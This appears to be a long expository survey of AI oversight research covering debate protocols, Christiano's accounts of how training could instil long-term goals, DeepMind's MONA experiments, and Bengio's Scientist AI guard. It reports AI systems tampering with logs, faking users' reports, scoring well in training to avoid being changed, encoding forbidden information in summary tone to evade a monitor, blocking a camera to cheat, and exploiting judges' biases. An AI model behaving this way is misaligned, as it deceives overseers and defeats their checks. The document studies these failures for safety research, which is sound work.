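If AI systems become good at strategy, people will need a way to check advice they could not have worked out themselves. One proposal is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue over a question, each exchange narrows the dispute to a smaller claim, and a person judges only the final claim. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems this way, rewarding the debater that wins. The method resembles amplification, except that an opponent rewarded for exposing mistakes chooses which part of the question to pursue.

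### How a debate narrows a question

In Irving and colleagues' simplest example, a traveller asks two debaters, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of argument until one debater has no answer, so the judge never has to compare beaches or temperatures. The method depends on their central claim that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

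A debate can also settle a question far too large for the judge, such as how many prime numbers there are below some limit. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. She must give a count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to her total, so at least one is false. Bob points to a false one, Alice splits that half in two, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

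Irving and colleagues generalise this in a theorem: with optimal play, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE. A polynomial-time judge is one whose working time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory limited in the same way, even if the computation takes exponentially long. If H is the judge's verdict on the question q, and the xs are the debaters' statements in turn, Alice can win when

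∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

She has an opening statement that lets her answer any reply Bob makes, and each reply after that, until the judge agrees with her.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best move, and that the judge applies an exact rule without error. Irving and colleagues therefore call it an analogy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) likewise warns against reading the theorem as a promise that people could supervise AI on such problems, and argues that research on oversight should focus on learning.

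The one experiment in the 2018 paper was small. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, and one argued for the right digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, which was an image classifier. The judge named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time from six random pixels and 48.2 per cent from four. In debates, the honest side beat every possible wrong digit on 88.9 per cent of the images with six pixels and 85.2 per cent with four. When the dishonest side did not have to commit to one wrong digit in advance, the honest side's success fell to 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. However, the debaters could not lie about a pixel, and no dispute lasted more than six moves.

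### One false claim in a hundred

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics problems, with judges who knew less physics. Dishonest debaters could stay vague, or change what their words meant halfway through. New rules dealt with these tricks, for example by letting a debater cross-examine a copy of the opponent that had seen only the earlier part of the debate. Since the debaters were human, the opponent's teammate played the copy. But the researchers found no remedy for the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater can locate.

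Suppose Alice argues in a debate that a suspect data centre is safe to leave running. Her argument depends on 100 subclaims about its equipment, staff and network traffic, all of which must be true, but one is false. Alice and her opponent, Bob, both know from seeing many such centres that her conclusion is wrong, but neither can tell which subclaim is false. Bob can only pick one at random for a judge to check, which exposes the error 1 per cent of the time. Alice wins the other 99 per cent of debates, so training rewards her for arguing this way.

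The judge can't solve the problem by siding with Bob whenever he says that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob can say the same when Alice defends a true conclusion with 100 true subclaims. The judge can't tell the two debates apart until somebody finds the false subclaim. If half of all such arguments contain one false subclaim, checking one random subclaim and finding it true lowers the chance that this argument is bad from 50 per cent to 49.7. After 50 such checks, the chance is still 33 per cent, and a judge who has to check nearly everything gains little from a debate. Precise probabilities don't help Bob either, because few judges can tell whether each subclaim is 99 per cent likely to be true, as he honestly estimates, or 100 per cent, as Alice says.

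Alice can build such an argument without knowing where its error is. Barnes and Christiano describe a method from formal logic. To defend a false statement F, she picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, but which one depends on whether A is true. She then defends each claim in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After seven rounds she has 128 claims. Exactly one is false, and finding it requires answering seven questions that neither debater can answer.

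Large numbers produce the same difficulty. A quick test can show that a 617-digit number is not prime without revealing its factors. If Alice claims that the number has no factor below some value X and none above X, Bob knows that one of the claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to say which. The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem by giving Bob unlimited computing power. For debaters with realistic limits, Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which experts believe is much smaller than PSPACE. Roughly, MA contains the conclusions whose proofs are short enough for the debaters to write out in full.

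Strategic questions are especially vulnerable to obfuscation. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident in a claim far more often than they can write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. For example, an investigator may suspect, from her experience with hundreds of similar cases, that a data centre's owner is lying, but explaining why to a judge would take a long list of uncertain judgements. If 100 independent judgements are each 99 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37 per cent, so a debater who objects that at least one is wrong, without saying which, may be correct.

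### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, take away Alice's hiding places by making her show all her work. The simplest version of *doubly-efficient debate* has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step that leads to her answer, in a form that a person could check.
2. Bob accepts the answer or names one step that he says is wrong.
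3. The judge checks only that step, using the earlier steps it depends on.

Bob can find a mistake by doing the whole task himself and looking for the first place where his work differs from Alice's. For a task of T steps, each debater's work grows as T log T, only slightly faster than the task itself, while the number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is. Alice can no longer claim that the 617-digit number has no factors, because she would have to write out more divisions than any computer could perform.

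People often disagree about whether a step is right, so in a second version, Alice gives a probability for each step. In a review of research on caffeine and learning, for example, she might say that three quarters of raters would call a certain study flawed. A random draw then gives the study a three-quarters chance of being left out of the review. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice loses if the share who call it flawed is too far from three quarters.

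The proof for this version requires that small errors have a limited effect on the final answer. If no single judgement's probability changes by more than x, the probability of the final answer must change by at most K × x. The number of human judgements grows as K², so for a task of 10,000 steps the method saves work only if K is well below 100. The constants are also large, so even with K = 1 the published rules require millions of judgements of the disputed step.

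A more basic limitation is that somebody must be able to write a complete argument that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short. For example, an AI might recognise a deceptive owner within a second from patterns in its training data, without having steps a person could follow. The debaters would then have to go back to splitting the question as they argue, which would make obfuscation possible again.

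### Asking for estimates instead of errors

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the splitting but no longer require Bob to find the error. Alice is now the *prover*, who splits the question, and Bob is the *estimator*, who only gives probabilities. A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question with yes or no, and Bob estimates the probability that the true answer is yes. Alice earns a small amount if his estimate agrees with her answer.
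2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high or too low, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, both separately and in combination.
4. A random draw from Bob's estimates gives an answer to each subclaim, and the rules work out what these answers imply for the claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
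5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. At the lowest level, a person judges the subclaim, and this judgement replaces the random draw.

The stakes rise each round. If Bob lies at the start and tells the truth later, an honest Alice gains more from his inconsistency than she lost to his lie, as long as her argument meets a condition called stability.

In the data-centre example, Bob says that exactly one of the 100 subclaims is false and that each has a 1 per cent chance of being false. Alice picks a subclaim and bets that it is more likely to be true than Bob's estimate of 99 per cent. If one subclaim is false and she can't tell which, she gains 0.01 in 99 debates out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so she gains nothing on average. Bob can now defeat the argument without locating its error, because Alice has to show that one of his estimates is wrong.

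The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of times the debaters can split a claim, and let ρ measure how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims.

- An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is stable, earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does.
- Against any strategy Alice chooses, there is a Bob with moderately more computing power who holds her average to P(Alice is right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. The margin η shrinks as Bob's computing power grows.

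Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. The second half does not require stability, so an obfuscated argument fails even when it is unstable. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the original theorem's definition of stability.

Bob's work grows as 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split, so he could not handle 100 subclaims at once. Alice would have to present them in small groups over several levels. The theorem proves only that a suitable Bob exists. Constructing him as the proof does requires the true answers, so there is no guarantee that training will find him. The proof also builds Bob's strategy out of Alice's, so it does not cover an Alice who knows things that Bob can't work out.

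### Which strategic arguments are stable

An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever the chance of error in each subclaim is at most ε, the chance of error in the conclusion is at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. If there are 300 studies, 200 favour the drug, and a critic must overturn 50 of those, or a quarter, to end the majority, so ρ = 4. The argument about the data centre has ρ = 100, because a 1 per cent chance of error in each subclaim can make the conclusion certainly false.

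A high ρ hurts an honest Alice. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true, and Bob falsely insists that one is wrong. Alice can expose him, but she gains only 0.01. If the designers have set the stakes for ρ = 4, with one split, she would have earned 1/16 if Bob had agreed at the start. Bob therefore profits by denying a true conclusion. Setting the stakes for ρ = 100 removes his advantage, but then an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/10,000, a very weak training signal.

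Questions about evidence will often meet the condition. The case that an unaligned AI is running in a data centre may rest on dozens of signs, such as power use, chip purchases and unexplained traffic, and can still hold if a few of them are wrong. Plans are less likely to meet the condition. A plan to contain the AI may require the defenders to find every copy, cut every connection and keep every guard loyal, and each requirement raises ρ by one. Planners can lower ρ with backups. If they have three working ways to shut the centre down and need only one, that step has ρ = 1, although a capable opponent will look for something that defeats all three.

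Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their method errs on the side of safety when it rejects a true but unstable argument. In the five-year task, this holds only if doing nothing is safe. When officials must either cut off a data centre tonight or watch it for another week, the arguments for both choices may be unstable, in which case the debate supports neither. The theorem also assumes that the human judgement at the lowest level is correct. If the last subclaim is a forecast, such as whether the owner would destroy evidence after a warning, the judge can only guess. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also lists the need for stable arguments as a limitation of prover-estimator debate, and proposes another protocol.

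### Real judges and real deployments

Irving and colleagues worried about *belief bias*, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes an experiment that accounted for judges' prior beliefs to separate the effect of each debate from what they already knew. People corrected their answers, while AI judges weaker than the debaters did not. Judges who started with low confidence benefited more, and highly confident judgements after the debate were more reliable. The weaker AI judges' failure to correct their answers counts against using weak AI in place of human judges to save time, although *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit when weak judges give rewards.

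*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) varies how facts are presented in debates while keeping the facts themselves fixed, and concludes that human judges' biases undermine the method. In the five-year task, a debater trained to win could learn to exploit such biases even while citing only true facts.

A developer would also have to show that good behaviour in debates carries over to real work. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sets out what this would take. The sketch concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The case for its safety rests on four claims: the AI has become good at debate, skill at debate makes it mostly honest, it will not become much less honest in use, and its work can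 tolerate some errors. To support the third claim, developers would keep training the AI while it works. Buhl and colleagues identify open problems that researchers must solve before the argument is convincing.

The fourth claim suits research, where colleagues can repeat a suspicious experiment, much better than it suits an emergency decision. The guarantees for prover-estimator debate hold on average over many questions, so an AI that answers 99.9 per cent of them honestly could still lie about the one that decides whether an unaligned AI escapes.

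Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks a more general question: how many messages do people and AI systems need to exchange before they agree, even if all of them are rational and cooperative and have unlimited computing power? For N participants and M tasks, each with at most D possible situations, Nayebi proves that they can bring their expectations within ε of one another, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages of order

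MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The term with D is the main obstacle, because a task described by only 40 yes-or-no facts has more than a trillion possible situations. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, which implies that no method can keep communication low when the number of tasks or participants becomes exponentially large. The result concerns participants who may start from different beliefs. If two participants start from the same beliefs, the number of messages they need for one task does not depend on D.

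According to the formula, narrow tasks make protective work easier in one respect, because a question about one night's logs involves far fewer possible situations than a question about a five-year plan. But splitting the plan among many AI systems increases both M and N, so getting them all to agree takes up some of the work saved.

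## Long plans from an AI that is rewarded one step at a time

If people can judge an AI's advice step by step, through debate or some other method, the AI may not need long-term goals of its own. Carlsmith argued this in a 2023 report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later. He thinks training an AI to pursue long-term goals makes such faking more likely, so he asks whether such training is necessary.

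He was partly answering Yudkowsky's claim about pivotal acts. He thinks this claim confuses the need for long-term plans that humans couldn't make with the need for a planner that cares how the future turns out, when a task may require only such plans.

### The billion-dollar adviser

Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year, but doesn't know how. An AI proposes a plan, and the person rewards it according to how good the plan looks. When circumstances change, the AI proposes the next steps, and the person scores those too. The AI cares only about the reward for its latest proposal. Carlsmith suggests thinking of it as a series of separate agents, each concerned with a very short time.

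If good proposals get the highest scores, the AI's best strategy is to make good proposals, and the person may end the year with a billion dollars. The AI plans a year ahead only because doing so earns it a reward the same day, so it has no incentive to gain power for later use.

The example works only if the person can recognise good next steps that they could not have thought of themselves, and can judge whether those steps are legal and ethical. The AI must also be too weak to seize control of the reward process, since otherwise it could reward itself. The example assumes that the AI cares only about immediate reward.

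In the five-year task, officials who consulted such an adviser every day would share the integration work with it rather than hand it over, because they would still hold the long-term goal. Carlsmith also notes that some goals are easier to achieve than others. Far more possible futures contain safe drinking water next year than a billion-dollar profit. Keeping unaligned AI from gaining a lasting hold resembles the easier goal until a capable unaligned AI tries hard to gain one, when it becomes more like the harder goal.

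Carlsmith lists four reasons why someone might accept the argument and remain pessimistic:

1. The tasks that matter most may be too hard for people even to check. Yudkowsky's molecular machines are the usual example.
2. Developers may be unable to build an AI with only short-term goals, because they have too little control over the goals that training produces.
3. Somebody could fairly easily turn a powerful short-horizon AI into a dangerous long-term planner.
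4. Training an AI directly on long-term results may work better, so people who use the safer method may fall behind.

He considers all four fair. On the first, he points out that if the AI learns to talk people into rewarding bad plans, they get plans that look good but don't work, which is better than getting plans for a takeover. (In the five-year task, a plan that doesn't work could still let some other AI escape.) On the third, he distinguishes an AI that people can misuse from one with dangerous goals of its own, since the wrong instructions can make even an aligned AI dangerous.

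The fourth applies to ordinary business, because companies want profits next year as well as good advice today. Even safety training encourages concern for the long term. A developer who trains a chatbot to refuse to help with a bomb wants it to refuse even if the bomb won't go off for ten years.

### How short-term training could produce long-term goals

Christiano explained the second problem in detail in 2022, in reply to an essay by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman. He agreed with them that deliberately focusing on narrow, short-term systems could significantly delay the point at which alignment failures become fatal, though not indefinitely. But he described two ways an AI could acquire long-term goals that nobody intended.

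His example of the first mechanism is a company that uses an AI to write software. The company can train it *by process*, which means reading the code, asking the AI to explain its decisions and scoring the work without running it. Or it can train it *by outcome*, which means running the code, measuring the load on the servers and seeing what users say in the first hour. Running the code reveals faults that a reader would miss, and the advantage grows as the AI becomes better than the people who review its work. But training by outcome rewards anything that makes the measurements look good, including code that alters the logs or fakes users' reports.

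Some weeks later, the company may discover the tampering, perhaps by contacting users directly. The obvious remedy is to label these cases as bad and train the AI on them. The AI may then learn not to tamper, or it may learn not to tamper in any way that people will discover within a few weeks. The examples fit both lessons equally well. An AI that learns the second has begun to care about what people will discover weeks later, although the company only wanted an hour's work from it. Each later discovery, followed by more training, can extend that concern further into the future. Eventually, the only tampering left is the kind that people never discover, or discover too late to correct.

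The same thing can happen without any training on the bad cases. Suppose 95 of a company's 100 AI systems have short-term goals and five have long-term ones. The 95 tamper when they benefit from it, and people eventually catch them. The five behave well because they are waiting for a better opportunity. If the company then keeps only the systems with clean records, it is left with the five that have long-term goals.

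Christiano's "wild guess" was a 40 per cent chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same techniques. One objection in the discussion was that at least some of the tampering would come to light, so companies would have to ignore a danger that hurts their own business. Christiano replied that they would notice it but could quickly train away any problem common enough to cost them money. They would not need to find out which of the two lessons the AI had learned. He thought experiments could probably reveal this, for example by testing whether an AI that behaves well would still take a decisive chance to seize control.

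In the second mechanism, which needs no tampering, an AI happens to acquire some long-term goal during training. It can usually serve that goal best if it still has the goal after training, so it has a reason to score well now and avoid being changed. A very wide range of long-term goals would therefore lead to good scores, whereas almost the only short-term goal that would is the goal of scoring well. An AI with either kind of goal behaves the same way in training, so developers can't use that behaviour to favour one over the other. This could happen even to an AI that is worse than people at long-term planning.

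Christiano called the idea speculative and estimated about a 25 per cent chance that this becomes a serious problem soon enough to matter and resists simple fixes. One reply in the same discussion was that much depends on how such an AI works internally. If it stores its goal separately from its planning, developers might be able to penalise long-range goals directly.

Training by process removes the incentive behind the first mechanism, because the AI gains nothing by faking results that no one uses to score it. This training does not prevent the second mechanism.

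### Rewarding approval instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) directly tested a version of training by process at Google DeepMind in *MONA*, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" ("myopic" means short-sighted). They wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an AI scores well by doing something its designers would reject if they understood it. A *multi-step* reward hack needs at least two steps that work together, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting its absence.

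The method changes *reinforcement learning*, in which an AI tries things out and learns to repeat whatever earns reward. Let rᵢ be the reward for step i, and let T be the last step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the AI learns to choose the step with the highest expected total of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ⁱr_T,

where γ is a number no greater than 1 that can give later rewards less weight. Under MONA, it learns to choose the step with the highest value of

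rᵢ + Aᵢ.

Here Aᵢ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The second formula depends on future outcomes only through the overseer's judgement. If a step makes it easier to cheat later, ordinary training credits the step with the rewards from the cheating, but MONA doesn't. The overseer doesn't need to detect the plan to cheat, as long as the overseer rates its first step no higher than an honest one.

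*MONA*, a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah about the paper, compares the strategies people can evaluate to an area lit by a spotlight. Methods such as debate try to widen the spotlight so that people can evaluate more strategies, while MONA gives the AI no incentive to use strategies outside it. Approval of a step may rest on the AI's own explanation or on thousands of hours of human research, but it must not depend on what actually happens after the step.

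Farquhar and colleagues also prove that this rule gives the AI no incentive to influence any later state or reward. The AI still has an incentive to influence the overseer's opinion of the present step, so MONA doesn't prevent flattery or misleading explanations.

### Three tests

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem, wrote ten tests that a correct program should pass, and then wrote the program. Another copy of the model set the first reward by scoring the tests for correctness, but it had no instructions to check whether they covered the whole problem. The second reward depended on how many of those tests the program passed.

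Suppose the first reward is 0.9 for thorough tests and 0.8 for trivial ones, and the second is the share of tests the program passes, which is 60 per cent of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. The first reward counts a tenth as much as the second. With γ = 1, ordinary training adds the two, giving 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 for thorough tests and 0.08 + 1 = 1.08 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. At the first step, MONA counts only the first reward, 0.09 against 0.08, which makes thorough tests the better choice.

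The real models behaved this way. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its programs did badly on tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote better programs. Both models wrote trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this behavior.

The result depends on the scorer rating thorough tests at least slightly higher. Filan (2025) raised this point in an interview with David Lindner, one of the researchers. If only correctness counted, a trivial test would score as high as a thorough one. Lindner acknowledged that the scorer probably had some bias towards thorough tests, and that the researchers had not run the experiment without it. He considered the bias realistic, because a person would also find ten nearly identical tests odd. So MONA can work with an overseer who doesn't understand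 the trick, but only if the overseer's vague preferences favour the desired behaviour.

The second test used invented loan applications. The applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The model first summarised the application without mentioning nationality, while a monitor penalised any hint of it. It then decided on the loan using only the summary. After ordinary training, the model's decisions were nearly perfect and the monitor found almost nothing. But when the researchers changed only the nationality, the decisions changed.

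The model had hidden the information in the tone of its summaries. In one summary, it wrote that a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 had "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed her nationality to English, it wrote a warning that she had very little disposable income. With MONA, the model scored about 70 per cent, the best possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

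In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still hid it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The accident suggests that the penalty did not cause the concealment here. The reward for good loan decisions was enough to make a hidden code useful.

The third test, Camera Dropbox, was a simple grid game in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the game when it detected a box falling in. An agent that blocked the camera's view could push in two boxes and score twice. An agent that planned many steps ahead learned to block the camera, while an agent trained with MONA did not. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the MONA agent had to look a few steps further ahead to do the job well, and it could still do so without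 cheating.

Farquhar and colleagues designed all three tests to make cheating easy to see, and both tests with language models had only two steps. A fourth test, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive because the agents never settled on collusion under ordinary training, so there was none for MONA to prevent.

### How results can leak into approval

One way to improve an overseer's forecasts is to simulate what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications. For each summary, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and they used the result of that decision as the approval score. The cheating came back, because the model learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy. Approval based on simulated results can therefore encourage the same tricks as reward based on real results.

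They therefore rank ways of constructing approval by how much the approval depends on results. In the safest, the overseers ask whether the step would help them finish the job themselves. At the other extreme, they let the AI finish the job and reward the step according to the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. A prediction market falls in between. Traders might notice the hidden code in a loan summary and bet that the decision will score well, and the overseer would then unknowingly reward the trick.

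Filan described the danger of an overseer who foresees a step's good result but not the dishonesty that will produce it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the result gives the step no extra credit, and one who foresees the dishonesty rejects it. For example, an AI might propose setting up a company that will clearly make money, while nobody can tell that it will do so by fraud. Lindner thought such a partial forecast unlikely when people think a plan through themselves, but he accepted that a prediction market could produce one. War games could also produce one in the five-year task. A plan might succeed in containing every simulated unaligned AI because it gives one defensive system control of the whole network, and officials who saw only the score would approve it.

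Ngo made a related objection in 2020, which Filan put to Lindner. In Ngo's example, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer imagines the finished book selling well, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. The overseer has been fooled, so even a reward for one paragraph encourages a long deception. Lindner agreed that the highest-scoring behaviour might be of this kind, but he thought training was unlikely to find it, because training would have to come across a first step that people happened to like for the wrong reason. That answer assumes the AI doesn't already have a long-term plan. If Christiano's second mechanism has given it one, the AI can choose its first steps deliberately.

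### When the overseer cannot see which steps are good

Using MONA means giving up good plans that people can't understand along with the bad ones. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an AI trained with MONA would have found that move difficult or impossible to learn.

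They also prove a minimum for how well such an AI performs. Suppose the approval for each step equals the result a human expert could expect if they took over after it. If training works perfectly, the AI will then earn at least as much reward as the expert from any starting position. It can do better, because it may find steps that the expert would recognise as good but would not have thought of. But it won't learn to take a step that helps only if followed by another that the expert would miss.

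Strategy against an intelligent opponent contains many such steps. Suppose the best response to a suspect account is to leave it open for three weeks, because suspending it would warn hidden copies of the AI elsewhere. If the overseers see only the risk of waiting, they will reward the adviser for recommending suspension, and it will learn to do so. The opponent may have learned from results and so not have this handicap. It could also notice that the defenders always suspend suspect accounts, and exploit that. The proof doesn't cover an opponent that adapts to the defenders, because it assumes an environment that follows fixed rules.

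Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought AlphaGo's move was a poor example of an incomprehensible plan. Lee took it seriously as soon as he saw it, and the commentators soon seemed to grasp the idea. Some surprising openings discovered by Go programs are harder to accept, but start to make sense after about ten more moves. Overseers who can explore a line of play might therefore approve many moves they would never have chosen. Filan suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. A good result would be encouraging, but an unaligned AI would hide most of its moves, whereas Go players can both see the whole board.

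A mistaken approval does less harm if the step is reversible. In a discussion below the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, one of the researchers imagined an agent booking a restaurant table. If the overseer mistakenly approves opening the menu, the agent can go back on its next step and has only wasted time. Officials can restore an account that they suspended by mistake, but they can't undo a decision that lets an AI copy itself to computers they don't control. Lindner advised Filan to make each step as long as possible, provided that the AI can't do catastrophic harm within it or set up a plan from which people can't recover. For an agent that now works for a day before anyone scores the result, that might mean judging its work every hour.

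Officials would want to learn from advice that turned out badly. They can use last month's failure to get better at judging tomorrow's advice. But if they go back and lower the adviser's score for last month's proposal, they are training it on outcomes, which restarts the process that Christiano described. Keeping the versions of the adviser with the best record has a similar effect, as his example of the 100 systems shows.

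### Follow-up work and current practice

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined data that the DeepMind researchers had released from the box-pushing game. In those data, an agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and an agent trained with MONA never did. This analysis confirms the published comparison but does not independently repeat the full training.

Heath's new experiment replaced the perfect approval with scores from small learned models. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent did what it was supposed to only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under perfect approval. It trained for 1,536 steps, while the original agents trained for about a million, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. One of the learned models also predicted whether a step belonged to a cheating strategy, so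 someone had to be able to identify cheating, which MONA is supposed to make unnecessary.

Heath also describes a case close to the protective task. An automated security system rewarded for raising few false alarms could gradually narrow its definition of an attack. Each adjustment would be easy to defend, but together they would leave the system unable to detect attacks. MONA would remove the reward for the combined effect, but an overseer could still approve every adjustment on its own merits, so somebody would still have to compare this month's settings with last year's.

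When Lindner spoke to Filan in June 2025, developers trained models in several ways. Training on human ratings typically optimises one response at a time, so it already resembles MONA. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, often received a reward only at the end. Developers who did reward separate steps usually trained the model to maximise the sum of those rewards. Farquhar and colleagues also used step-by-step rewards in all of their ordinary training, but the models still cheated.

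Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025, because developers could still notice most reward hacking and correct it. When a reader of the blog post asked why companies weren't already using the method if it worked, one of the researchers replied that serious reward hacking was still rare and that MONA often lowers the reward developers can measure. Training by approval is also expensive. A company can often check the result of a week-long job with a single test, but approval requires it to pay for a careful judgement of every step.

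## A non-agentic AI that judges each action of other AIs

People may not have the time to approve an AI's work step by step. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving part of this approval work to an AI that has no goals of its own. The lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a Turing Award winner. The proposed AI, called *Scientist AI*, would explain and predict events without trying to influence them. One use would be to guard against harmful actions by other AIs. Before another AI acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the action would be blocked if that probability exceeded a set threshold.

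Bengio and colleagues think an AI risks escaping human control only if it has intelligence, goals and a range of possible actions. Scientist AI would have the intelligence, and its knowledge could be as broad as any other system's. But its designers would train it to have no goals, and its only possible action would be to return a probability.

### From observations to a decision

The first part of the system, the *world model*, generates theories about what causes what. It weights each theory by how well it fits the data and how simple it is:

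P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory).

The first factor on the right, the *prior*, halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. So if one theory is ten bits longer than another, the two are equally probable only if the longer one fits the data 1,024 times as well.

The world model also separates claims from facts. If an AI reports that a file transfer was a routine backup, the data record only that the AI made this report. The system separately estimates the probability that the report is true.

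The second part, the *inference machine*, answers questions by taking a weighted average of the plausible theories' predictions. Suppose the transfer is a backup with probability 90 per cent, a software fault with probability 9 per cent, and an AI copying itself with probability 1 per cent. If the chances of serious harm in these cases are zero, 1 per cent and 50 per cent, the weighted average is about 0.6 per cent. A system that kept only the most likely theory would put the risk at zero. In practice there are too many theories to average directly, so a neural network learns to approximate the average.

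When Scientist AI works as a guard, it also considers different readings of the safety rule. For example, "Do not disrupt essential services" may or may not cover a hospital's backup server. The guard estimates the probability that an action violates at least one plausible reading, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. It also rejects requests that assume something contradictory or almost impossible. Probabilities that depend on an impossible assumption are undefined, so an agent could exploit such a request to get any answer.

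### A bound on the true risk

Averaging the theories' predictions can mislead when the true theory has little weight. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If all the members are equally credible, the guard is safe only if it follows the one who predicts the most harm. It can ignore members who are much less credible than the others.

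They turn this into a guarantee. The guard ranks the theories by their current probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. Let δ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every action at every time,

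true risk of harm ≤ highest risk under any theory the guard keeps.

The proof assumes that the true theory is on the list, that its prior is above zero, and that the theories could in principle be numbered one by one. It also assumes that the guard knows the exact probabilities, which no computer could work out for a realistic problem, and that somebody has defined harm in a way that lets every theory predict it. The observations don't have to be independent of one another. (A simpler bound requires independent observations and holds only after enough of them, without specifying how many.)

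The guarantee becomes less practical in a complicated world. If the prior halves with each bit of a theory's length, a true theory 100 bits long has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰, and a full description of the world would be far longer. Limiting the chance of failure to 1 per cent would then require an α below 10⁻³². A guard that considers such improbable theories will probably find one that predicts disaster from almost any action.

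Bengio and colleagues saw this trade-off in a small game. On each of up to 25 turns, an agent chose one of ten actions and received a reward. A reward above a set limit caused an explosion, which ended the game. The 1,024 candidate theories were all equally likely at the start, so a 95 per cent guarantee required α below about 0.00005. Guards with a very low α kept explosions rare but rejected almost every action. Guards with a high α usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50 per cent chance of an explosion.

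Tampering with records is another difficulty. Until someone falsifies the records, "harm happened" and "harm was recorded" fit the data equally well, so the guard cannot learn which of the two it is predicting. The suggested remedy is for the guard to keep both theories and count tampering itself as harm, so that it blocks the first attempt.

### When small risks add up

A guard that calculates the exact risk of every action can still fail over a long sequence. In the game, the agent often died even when the guard used the true theory with a threshold of 10 per cent. If every action carries a 10 per cent risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 per cent.

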